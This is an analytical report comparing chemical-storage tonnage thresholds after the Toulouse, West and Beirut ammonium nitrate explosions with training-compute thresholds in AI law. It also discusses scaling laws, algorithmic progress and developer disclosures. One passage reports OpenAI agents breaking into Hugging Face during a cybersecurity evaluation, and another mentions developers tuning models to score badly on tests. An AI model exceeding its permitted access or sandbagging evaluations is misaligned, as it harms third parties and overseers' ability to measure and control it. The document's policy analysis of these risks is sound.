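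Estimates of the Beirut explosion's force vary widely. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) used seismic, sound and satellite data to estimate 130 to 2,000 tonnes of TNT. *Beirut explosion* (Aouad and colleagues, 2021) measured the fireball's growth in amateur videos and found about 200 tonnes, which fits the FBI's estimate well. A later analysis, *Trilateration of blast wave arrival time*, used the times when the shock wave reached different cameras and found about 520 tonnes. An explosion of that size would take about 1,300 tonnes of pure ammonium nitrate, more than twice the FBI's estimate, or about 630 tonnes if the ammonium nitrate had mixed with fuel, which would make it more powerful.

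| | Toulouse | West | Beirut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate on the site | Stores for about 31,000 tonnes, with 300–400 in the building that exploded | About 130–145 tonnes, including the railcar | 2,750 tonnes delivered; amount left in 2020 disputed |
| Amount that exploded | 20–120 tonnes | About 27 tonnes | About 552 tonnes, by the FBI's estimate |
| TNT equivalent | 20–40 tonnes | About 11 tonnes | 130–2,000 tonnes |
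| Deaths | 31 | 15 | 218 |
| Surroundings | Edge of a large city; deaths up to 500 metres away | Apartments at about 140 metres, nursing home at about 150 | Densely populated commercial and residential area |
| Regulation | Upper tier of Seveso II | No federal rule that dealt adequately with fertiliser-grade material | Lebanese law classed it as a material for making explosives |

The three explosions rank in the same order by death toll as by TNT equivalent, but in a different order by the quantity on site. The Toulouse site had storage for 11 times as much ammonium nitrate as the ship brought to Beirut, yet seven times as many people died in Beirut. Inspectors estimated that 4,800 tonnes lay under the rubble at Toulouse after the explosion, more than the whole Beirut cargo.

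### How far a blast reaches

An explosion pushes a shock wave outwards, and its energy spreads through a growing volume of air. That volume increases with the cube of the distance. Two explosions therefore produce the same pressure where the mass of explosive divided by the cube of the distance is the same. If W is the mass and R is the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure, then

R2 = R1 × (W2/W1)^(1/3)

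*Explosion analysis from images* (2020) applies the same cube-root scaling to videos of the Beirut explosion. Under this scaling, the radius and the area inside it both grow much more slowly than the mass.

| Explosive mass multiplied by | Radius multiplied by | Area multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 4.64 |
| 100 | 4.64 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

In French safety studies, the threshold for possible deaths is a pressure of 140 millibars above normal, about a seventh of atmospheric pressure, and the threshold for lasting injuries is 50 millibars. At Toulouse, experts estimated that the blast reached 140 millibars at 280 to 350 metres from the explosion and 50 millibars at 680 to 860 metres. The upper distance in each range is about 1.26 times the lower one, as the formula predicts for twice the mass, probably because the experts used the formula to calculate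 both. The match therefore does not test the formula.

West is a better test. Scaling the Toulouse distances down to West's 11 tonnes of TNT gives about 230 metres for the first pressure and 560 metres for the second. An apartment building, a nursing home and a school within 170 metres of the fertiliser plant were damaged beyond repair, as was the high school at 385 metres. The middle school, at about 610 metres, had serious but repairable damage. The formula doesn't account for the shape and strength of buildings, but it gives a reasonable idea of where the worst damage was.

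For Beirut, an explosion equivalent to 520 tonnes of TNT would give an inner radius of 830 metres and an outer radius of 2 kilometres. The inner radius would be about 600 metres if the true figure was 200 tonnes, and a little over a kilometre if it was 1,000 tonnes. Because the radius grows with the cube root of the explosion's size, estimates of size that differ fivefold give radii that differ by only about 70 per cent.

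Deaths in the three explosions rose roughly in line with the area the blast covered. If the Beirut explosion equalled 520 tonnes of TNT, it was about 46 times as powerful as the one at West and would have covered 13 times the area. It killed between 14 and 15 times as many people. The Toulouse explosion, at 30 tonnes of TNT, would have covered 1.9 times the area of the West explosion, and it killed twice as many people. The match is partly luck, because most of the dead at West had gone there to fight the fire and the three places were not equally crowded.

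The summation rule, by contrast, treats danger as proportional to tonnage. One store of 100 tonnes of an explosive counts the same toward a threshold as ten separate stores of 10 tonnes each. But an explosion in one of the small stores would affect only about a fifth of the area that an explosion in the large one could, if it did not set off the others. No comparable formula relates an AI model's training compute to the harm the model could do.

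### Fire, contamination and confinement

Ammonium nitrate does not detonate easily. When it gets hot, it melts and gives off gas, and if the gas cannot escape, the pressure rises and the reaction speeds up. Fuel, soot and some chlorine compounds also make it more sensitive. These conditions largely determine whether a stock explodes, and tonnage does not measure them.

At West, the company kept the fertiliser in plywood bins inside a wooden building with no automatic sprinklers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the bins' construction, the other building materials and the lack of sprinklers plausibly contributed to the detonation. The cause of the fire was still undetermined when the Board reported in January 2016, and faulty wiring, an electric golf cart and arson were all possible. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone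 had started the fire deliberately.

In their final report in 2006, court-appointed experts concluded that the Toulouse explosion happened because someone had tipped a contaminated load onto the main pile about 20 minutes earlier. The load was 500 kilograms of ammonium nitrate mixed with a few dozen kilograms of a chlorine compound used in swimming pools. Not everyone involved accepted this account. If it is right, an amount of the chlorine compound far too small to change the site's tier set off several hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate.

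In Beirut, port officials kept the ammonium nitrate in a poorly ventilated building beside flammable or explosive materials, reportedly including fireworks. At Oppau in Germany in 1921, workers used explosives to break up a pile of fertiliser that had stuck together, and the resulting explosion killed 561 people, more than died in Beirut. A smaller pile would have done less damage, but the workers' use of explosives caused the accident.

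### Who was nearby, and what the law required

The time of day also mattered at West. The explosion came at 7.51 in the evening, when the school 170 metres away was presumably almost empty. At Toulouse it came at 10.17 on a weekday morning, and a collapsing structure killed a student at a college 500 metres away. Towns had also grown towards both sites. The fertiliser building at West was built in 1961, before the nursing home, the apartments and the nearest schools. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found 19 other places in Texas that kept more than 4.5 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

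Seveso III does not adjust its thresholds for any of this. West had at most about 145 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, or 12 per cent of the 1,250 tonnes at which duties begin for sound fertiliser, so that stock alone would not have brought it into the European scheme. AIHA's *CSB* (2016), a news item from an occupational health association, reports that neither of the two main US federal agencies adequately regulated this grade. The company had a risk management plan, but it was for its ammonia, and an insurer had noted in 2006 that it was out of date. The local fire department had no plan for a fire at the site and probably did not know that the fertiliser could detonate.

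The Toulouse site, by contrast, had upper-tier duties, and inspectors had visited four months before the explosion. The store had permission for 500 tonnes, according to FABIG's *AZF (Azote de France) fertilizer factory, Toulouse, France, 21 September 2001*, so it was also within its own limit. The thresholds had identified a dangerous site, but the operator's safety studies left out the accident that happened, a detonation of ammonium nitrate, because past experience suggested that it was unlikely.

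If all 2,750 tonnes were still there, the Beirut cargo would have been in the upper tier as technical-grade material and in the lower tier as fertiliser grade. Its nitrogen content was high enough that Lebanese law required the army to approve its import. The army command knew about the cargo but said it had no need for it. Human Rights Watch found that senior officials had received warnings and failed to act.

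### Why toxic clouds are different

Unlike a blast, which travels in every direction and is over almost at once, a toxic cloud drifts downwind for minutes or hours and may miss most of the people around a site. The harm depends on how concentrated the gas is and how long people breathe it, so the weather and closed windows both matter. In simple models of a steady leak, releasing gas ten times as fast carries a given concentration roughly three to four times as far, whereas ten times as much explosive multiplies the radius of a blast by 2.15.

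The total stock matters less in a gas leak than how fast the gas escapes, which depends on the size of the hole and the pressure behind it. Chlorine escapes at much the same rate from a 10-tonne tank as from a 100-tonne tank with the same hole and pressure. The larger tank can leak for longer, but workers may close a valve before either is empty.

Storage conditions also affect how much harm a given tonnage can do. Chlorine is normally stored as a liquid under pressure. If its tank bursts on a warm day, nearly a fifth of the chlorine turns into gas almost immediately, and droplets carry more into the air. A liquid kept cold enough to need no pressure forms a pool instead and evaporates more slowly. Britain's 1982 regulations made this distinction for liquefied petroleum gas, which is dangerous because it burns. Their *List of Hazardous Substances* set thresholds of 25 tonnes for gas under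 pressure and 50 tonnes for refrigerated gas.

The harm from a stored chemical can depend heavily on whether it escapes. The Toulouse factory had two 56-tonne tankers of chlorine, together more than four times the upper-tier threshold, and a 315-tonne tank of ammonia under pressure. The ammonia tank was 300 metres from the explosion, and a building shielded it but was heavily damaged. The chlorine was more than 500 metres away, and the blast damaged the building around it but not the tankers. Neither stock added to the death toll, but if the tanks had burst, the same tonnage could have caused a much worse disaster than the explosion.

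### Where the quantities came from

The European thresholds originated in Britain. At Flixborough in 1974, a badly designed modification to a chemical plant failed and several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped. The vapour exploded, killing 28 people and damaging 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to Williams (1992). The Health and Safety Executive then set up an expert group, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Barrell's *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations* describes how the committee's first report, in 1976, recommended requiring companies to notify the authorities of hazardous sites, and how draft regulations followed in 1978.

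Wilson's damage-zone calculation shows that someone could have derived the British figures from likely damage, but not that the committee did so.

Britain was meanwhile negotiating the first Seveso directive. In May 1978 a minister told Parliament that British negotiators were well aware that the directive needed to be compatible with the planned regulations (Hansard, 1978). Marshall (1982) wrote that the idea of "major hazards" began in the UK and reached the European Community because of the Seveso accident.

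Only some of the British thresholds are still in use. Chlorine had a threshold of 10 tonnes in 1982 and has the same lower-tier threshold now. The British threshold for bromine was 40 tonnes, but *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, set it at 20. The threshold for phosgene has fallen from 2 tonnes to 0.3, while the one for propane under pressure has risen from 25 to 50. Better data may explain some of these changes. Others were compromises, like the high thresholds for petroleum products.

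The lower-tier thresholds for different grades of ammonium nitrate do not mark equal amounts of potential damage. The threshold for fertiliser grade is 1,250 tonnes. If all of it detonated, the explosion would equal up to 500 tonnes of TNT, about the size of the Beirut explosion on the later estimate. The threshold for rejected material is 10 tonnes, which would equal about 4 tonnes of TNT, or a third of the explosion at West. The difference makes sense only if legislators also considered how likely each grade was to detonate, and how much of it would. The thresholds therefore include a judgement about likelihood, based on the substance rather than the site.

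The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the thresholds in its Risk Management Program, the nearest American equivalent to Seveso, more systematically. It considered how toxic or flammable each chemical was, how easily it would disperse and how much could cause death or serious injury (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, 2007). It then sorted the chemicals into seven levels, from 500 to 20,000 pounds (about 0.2 to 9 tonnes). The American threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes), about a ninth of the European one. It applies to the amount in a single process, which is closer than the whole site's total to the amount that could escape at once.

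### Accidents at 15,000 American sites

Three explosions cannot show whether sites with more chemicals have more accidents, because all three sites had an accident. The American programme allows a wider comparison because companies above a threshold must report on the previous five years even for sites that had no accidents. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2003) analysed the reports for 1995–1999, which covered 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. In the first round, 15,145 sites filed reports.

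The researchers gave each site a "total hazard" score. For every chemical, they divided the largest quantity on the site by its threshold and counted how many times the threshold would have to double to reach that quantity. They then added up the results:

total hazard = log2(q1/T1) + log2(q2/T2) + …

Here q is the quantity of a chemical and T is its American threshold. A site with one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, because 32 is 2^5. A site with five chemicals, each at twice its threshold, also scores 5.

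| Total hazard score | Chance of at least one accident in five years | Chance of a worker injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Less than 4% | About 3–4% |
| 50–150 | About 40% | About 30% |
| 300–400 | Close to 100% | 50–60% |

The figures in the last row are less certain, especially for injuries, but larger stocks clearly go with more accidents in these data. The score also rises with the number of chemicals, which matters most at high scores. A site with ten chemicals at 32 times their thresholds would score 50, while a site with only one chemical would need about a million billion times the threshold. High-scoring sites are therefore more complex, with more pipes, valves and reactions that can go wrong. The study did not separate the effects of complexity and tonnage.

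The chance of an accident also rose with the number of employees, from under 3 per cent at sites with fewer than ten full-time workers to nearly 30 per cent at those with 1,000. Sites subject to a federal workplace standard for hazardous processes had a much higher risk than others, and their size and hazard score explained only about half of the difference.

Changes over time are harder to reconcile with the idea that more tonnage in itself makes accidents more likely. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 sites that reported in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. The sites' hazard scores rose significantly between the two rounds, but their accident rate fell, mainly because fewer accidents injured workers. Accidents with off-site consequences did not become less common, and severity did not change significantly. The rules or better management may have offset the larger stocks. Companies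 may also have reported differently, and they certainly calculated their quantities in different ways.

Although the stocks at these sites had grown, the reach of the worst-case accidents that the companies calculated barely changed. One likely reason is that American rules define the worst case as the loss of the largest single vessel or pipe, so a second tank of the same size does not change it. Tonnage is most useful for estimating the largest harm a site could plausibly cause, mainly when the whole quantity could explode or escape together. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of an accident, which depends more on what the operator does with the chemicals.

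## Frontier Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. However, the laws of California, New York and Illinois reserve the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

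The mass of explosive that detonates determines how far the blast reaches. McCandlish's announcement is evidence that a model's abilities do not depend on training compute in an equally stable way, which would make compute less useful to regulators than explosive mass.

### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better training algorithms, and not only to more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. He still considers compute essential to AI research.

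Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a note that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog. At about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $30 million would pay for roughly 4 × 10^25. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but most of the 2026 models were still under 10^26.

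Anthropic did not give a figure for any particular model or publish its counting method. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the discussion site LessWrong. This leaves open whether the totals include the computation used to write synthetic data, and whether Anthropic distilled any of the models from larger ones.

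It is also unclear which models are below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He thought several versions of the smaller Claude Opus had probably used less. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* he had guessed that Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27, or 13 times the American threshold. His figures are guesses, and he has already lowered the one for Opus because of the disclosure.

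If at least one Anthropic model is above 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer under California law and must meet the duties that apply to developers. But it does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a model below the threshold, however capable that model is. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover any Claude model between the two figures, but some Claude models may fall below it too, since Anthropic stated that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

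### Scaling laws

The case for counting operations rests on a finding in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text outside its training data.

The usual measure of prediction error is called loss. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

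loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The loss would be 1.39 if the probability were one quarter and zero if it were one.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. When the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, the relation is approximately

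loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |

Some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit a line to their losses, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The scaling law holds for a given way of building and training a model, and a better method improves performance at the same compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The models had used about the same compute, so a compute threshold could not have distinguished them. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens, and it scored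 over seven percentage points higher on a broad test of academic knowledge.

### Why compute is convenient to regulate

Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, value compute partly because a company can estimate it before training. Large training runs need thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A law can therefore impose duties such as protection against theft before the model exists. Regulators cannot test a model's abilities before it is trained, or count its users before its release.

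Outsiders can also check compute without learning a developer's secrets, such as its training data or parameters. A developer renting 30,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. The cloud company that owns the chips knows how many it rented out and for how long, so it can calculate the most operations its customer could have performed.

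The check could be wrong by a factor of two if an outsider knows which chips were used and for how long, but not whether they worked with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Many chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, and under the laws an operation counts the same in either format. When Nesov revised his guess for Opus, he halved the amount of hardware and switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which together cut the estimated number of operations to about a quarter.

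Heim and Koessler see another advantage in compute thresholds, which is that compute is hard to game. A developer might adjust a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but reducing the training compute makes the model worse if nothing else changes. That condition matters because a developer with a better algorithm can cut compute without losing capability.

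They would count only pretraining compute, unlike the EU and California. Scaling laws describe pretraining, and later training used little compute in 2024, usually around 1 per cent of the pretraining amount and at most about 14 per cent for the language models they knew of. They also thought it impractical to recount after every round of fine-tuning. The argument that later training uses little compute is now much weaker, as DeepSeek-R1 shows, and a pretraining count would leave out much of the training that makes models capable.

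### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that lawmakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at what scale.

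Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months later, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B used less than a fifth of the compute, and Hooker pointed out that it easily outperforms Falcon 180B.

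Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. Citing Hooker, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they argue that she misjudges what a threshold is for. A regulator with thousands of models to consider needs an easy way to set aside the great majority that almost certainly can't cause large-scale harm. It can then test the rest properly and base the expensive safeguards on the results. They think a cruder measure should directly trigger lighter duties.

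Regulators use such filters elsewhere. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users identifies the platforms worth examining, although it does not measure how harmful they are.

This answer works well when a harmless model is above the threshold, because the developer pays for some unnecessary tests and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. It works poorly when a dangerous model is below the threshold, because nobody has to run the tests that would correct the mistake. A crude filter should therefore err toward including harmless models. McCandlish's disclosure concerns the second case. According to IT之家, he warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some of the more capable models, and Anthropic now recommends a lower one.

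### How quickly the compute for a given ability falls

If algorithms improve steadily, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by the same factor each year:

compute needed after t years = original compute / r^t

Here r is the factor by which the number of operations needed for a given ability falls each year. If r is 3, the number falls ninefold in two years, so an ability that took 10^26 operations would then take about 1.1 × 10^25.

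The most widely used measurement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute language models needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the pace had risen to about a fourfold reduction each year.

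| Rate | Factor per year | 10^26 becomes, after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

In every row, what took 10^26 operations in one year takes less than a third of that two years later. The differences between the rates still matter to legislators. At the slowest rate, a threshold keeps its meaning for most of a parliamentary term, but at the fastest it would become outdated before most legislatures could finish revising it. None of these rates covers 2026, and no published yearly figure seems to.

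A single rate may also mislead because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of the effect. Efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but improvements that work about equally well at any scale could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute.

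This means the laws' 10^26 and 10^23 thresholds may go out of date at different speeds. A discovery that makes the largest models four times as efficient might barely help a university laboratory.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures measure how well each pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

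According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. That increase looks small given the difference in ability between a 2022 chatbot and a system that does original mathematics.

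METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times.

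A scaling law alone would not produce this pattern. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so a company whose compute grows at a steady rate should see its progress slow. A speed-up means that the company's compute suddenly grew faster, its algorithms or data improved, or the measurement changed.

Some of the recent acceleration may be catching up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, near the bend in METR's graph, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one won't last. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years averages about 0.06 a year, well above the old rate and well below the new one.

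The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that.

Whether a compute threshold works depends more on why models improve than on how fast. If the loss of OpenAI's models fell because the company trained with far more compute, a threshold of 10^26 operations would work as intended, since the better models would be above it. If the loss fell because of better algorithms, models could improve just as much without getting any closer to the threshold. Telling these explanations apart requires both loss and compute figures for the same models, and most developers keep their compute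 figures secret. Anthropic's statement suggests that better algorithms account for much of the improvement, at least in its own models.

Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a proxy, because it reflects improvements in algorithms. But a developer knows a model's loss for certain only after pretraining, and two companies' figures are not comparable if the companies use different test data or divide text into tokens differently. Loss measured at the end of pretraining also doesn't reflect any later changes to the model.

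### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table compares models on Anthropic's internal index, which combines the results of many tests. The scores come from Radar Digital and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

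| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, though the scores are not strictly comparable because Anthropic tested the models under different settings. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, must have come from later training and from reasoning, because OpenAI's curve barely moved in that period.

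The compute thresholds in both the EU and California correctly count the computation used for reinforcement learning, but they fail to count inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer a question.

At about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 8 × 10^16. If the user has it make 1,000 such attempts and keeps the best result, the total is about 8 × 10^19, which is 100,000 times as much as the short answer but less than a millionth of 10^26. A user can therefore get a much better answer with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a better model, without changing the training total.

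Caputo (2025) warned of this difficulty in January 2025, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He wrote that governments were basing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. The trend since then supports him. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, around the time when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

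Inference compute may also explain why, in METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026 but the main capability indices did not. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

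A model therefore has no single level of ability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #172* that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wants developers to publish test scores alongside the tokens, money or time the model used. Mowshowitz thinks safety testers should keep adding inference compute until more no longer helps much. Otherwise a model could pass a test run with little compute but be dangerous in the hands of an attacker who uses much more.

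Seveso III lowers the qualifying quantity for a flammable solvent kept above its boiling point, but no compute threshold depends on how long a model may work on a problem.

### From compute to capability

A regulator who uses training compute to predict harm assumes that more compute means greater general ability, that greater general ability means more dangerous ability, and that dangerous ability leads to harm. The evidence for each assumption is different.

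The first has the best evidence. Within one family of models trained in the same way, more compute reliably reduces loss, and lower loss usually comes with better performance on tests. But Heim and Koessler list exceptions. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although a few of those trends reversed at still larger sizes. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Sometimes this is only because near misses get no credit on the test, but a person who wants working instructions for an attack also needs the exact answer.

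Nobody has a formula for predicting particular abilities from loss. After OpenAI published its figures, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but it cannot tell from the curve what they will be.

The link between training compute and capability is much weaker when comparing models from different families or years. Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B with a fifth of the compute, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is still informative at the extremes. No algorithm so far has made a model trained on 10^21 operations competitive with the best models of 2026, so compute works better for ruling out small models than for ranking large ones.

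### From general ability to dangerous ability

The second link is strongest in cybersecurity. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill as writing and fixing code, so a model that improves at programming tends to improve at hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5, a general model, the most capable on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

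The lag between published and private models also suggests that cyber ability rises with general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that GLM-5.3, the best model with public parameters, was six to seven months behind the leading private models in cyber ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek had estimated that its own V4, released in April, was three to six months behind the leading models in general ability. The two lags are similar, though they concern different models.

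The link between training compute and capability is looser in biology, because capability there also depends on what the training data covers. Evo 2, for example, is weak on viruses that infect people because its training data excluded them. General language models are trained on biology along with other subjects, so one cannot assume they have a similar gap.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training does not remove the ability, but it changes what an ordinary user can get from the model. Two models with the same compute and general score can therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

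Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The scheme that Heim and Koessler recommend needs good tests at its second stage, so it becomes less reliable if models become too capable for the tests to measure well.

### From dangerous ability to harm

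The evidence for the third link is limited, and some of it is reassuring. On 7 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched a few months earlier. If dangerous ability quickly led to everyday harm, one might have expected a rise.

However, the finding covers only ordinary people over a short period. Attacks on companies might not show up in it, and neither would the rare catastrophes that the AI laws mainly address. Even a region with a badly run chemical plant has no major accidents in most years.

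Whether a model's ability causes harm depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler name the number and skill of the people who want to misuse it, how well society can withstand an attack, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal exploit them or help the company that wrote the software fix them, and the result may depend on who runs the model first.

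Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left this incident outside regulation. A training total would not have shown whether the evaluators had properly isolated the agents, just as the tonnage at Toulouse did not show that someone had tipped a contaminated load onto the pile.

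### Compared with the law of blast

Explosives also have several steps between quantity and harm, and two of them are hard to predict. An inspector who finds 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate does not know how much of it, if any, would detonate, or how many people would be nearby. But for a given mass that explodes, the cube-root rule very reliably predicts how far the blast reaches.

| | Explosive mass and blast | Training compute and AI |
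|---|---|---|
| What the formula predicts | The distance at which pressure can kill or injure | Prediction error on text |
| Why it holds | Energy spreads through a volume of air | Observed in past training runs |
| Whether it changes with time | No | Yes, whenever methods improve |
| Effect of doubling the quantity | Radius grows by 26 per cent | Loss falls by about 3 per cent, with no fixed effect on ability |
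| Steps from prediction to harm | Who and what is within the radius | General ability, dangerous ability, then use and defences |

The blast formula estimates something that injures people directly, whereas the scaling law estimates how well a model predicts the next token, which is harmless in itself. Each step from that prediction to harm adds uncertainty that nobody has expressed in an equation.

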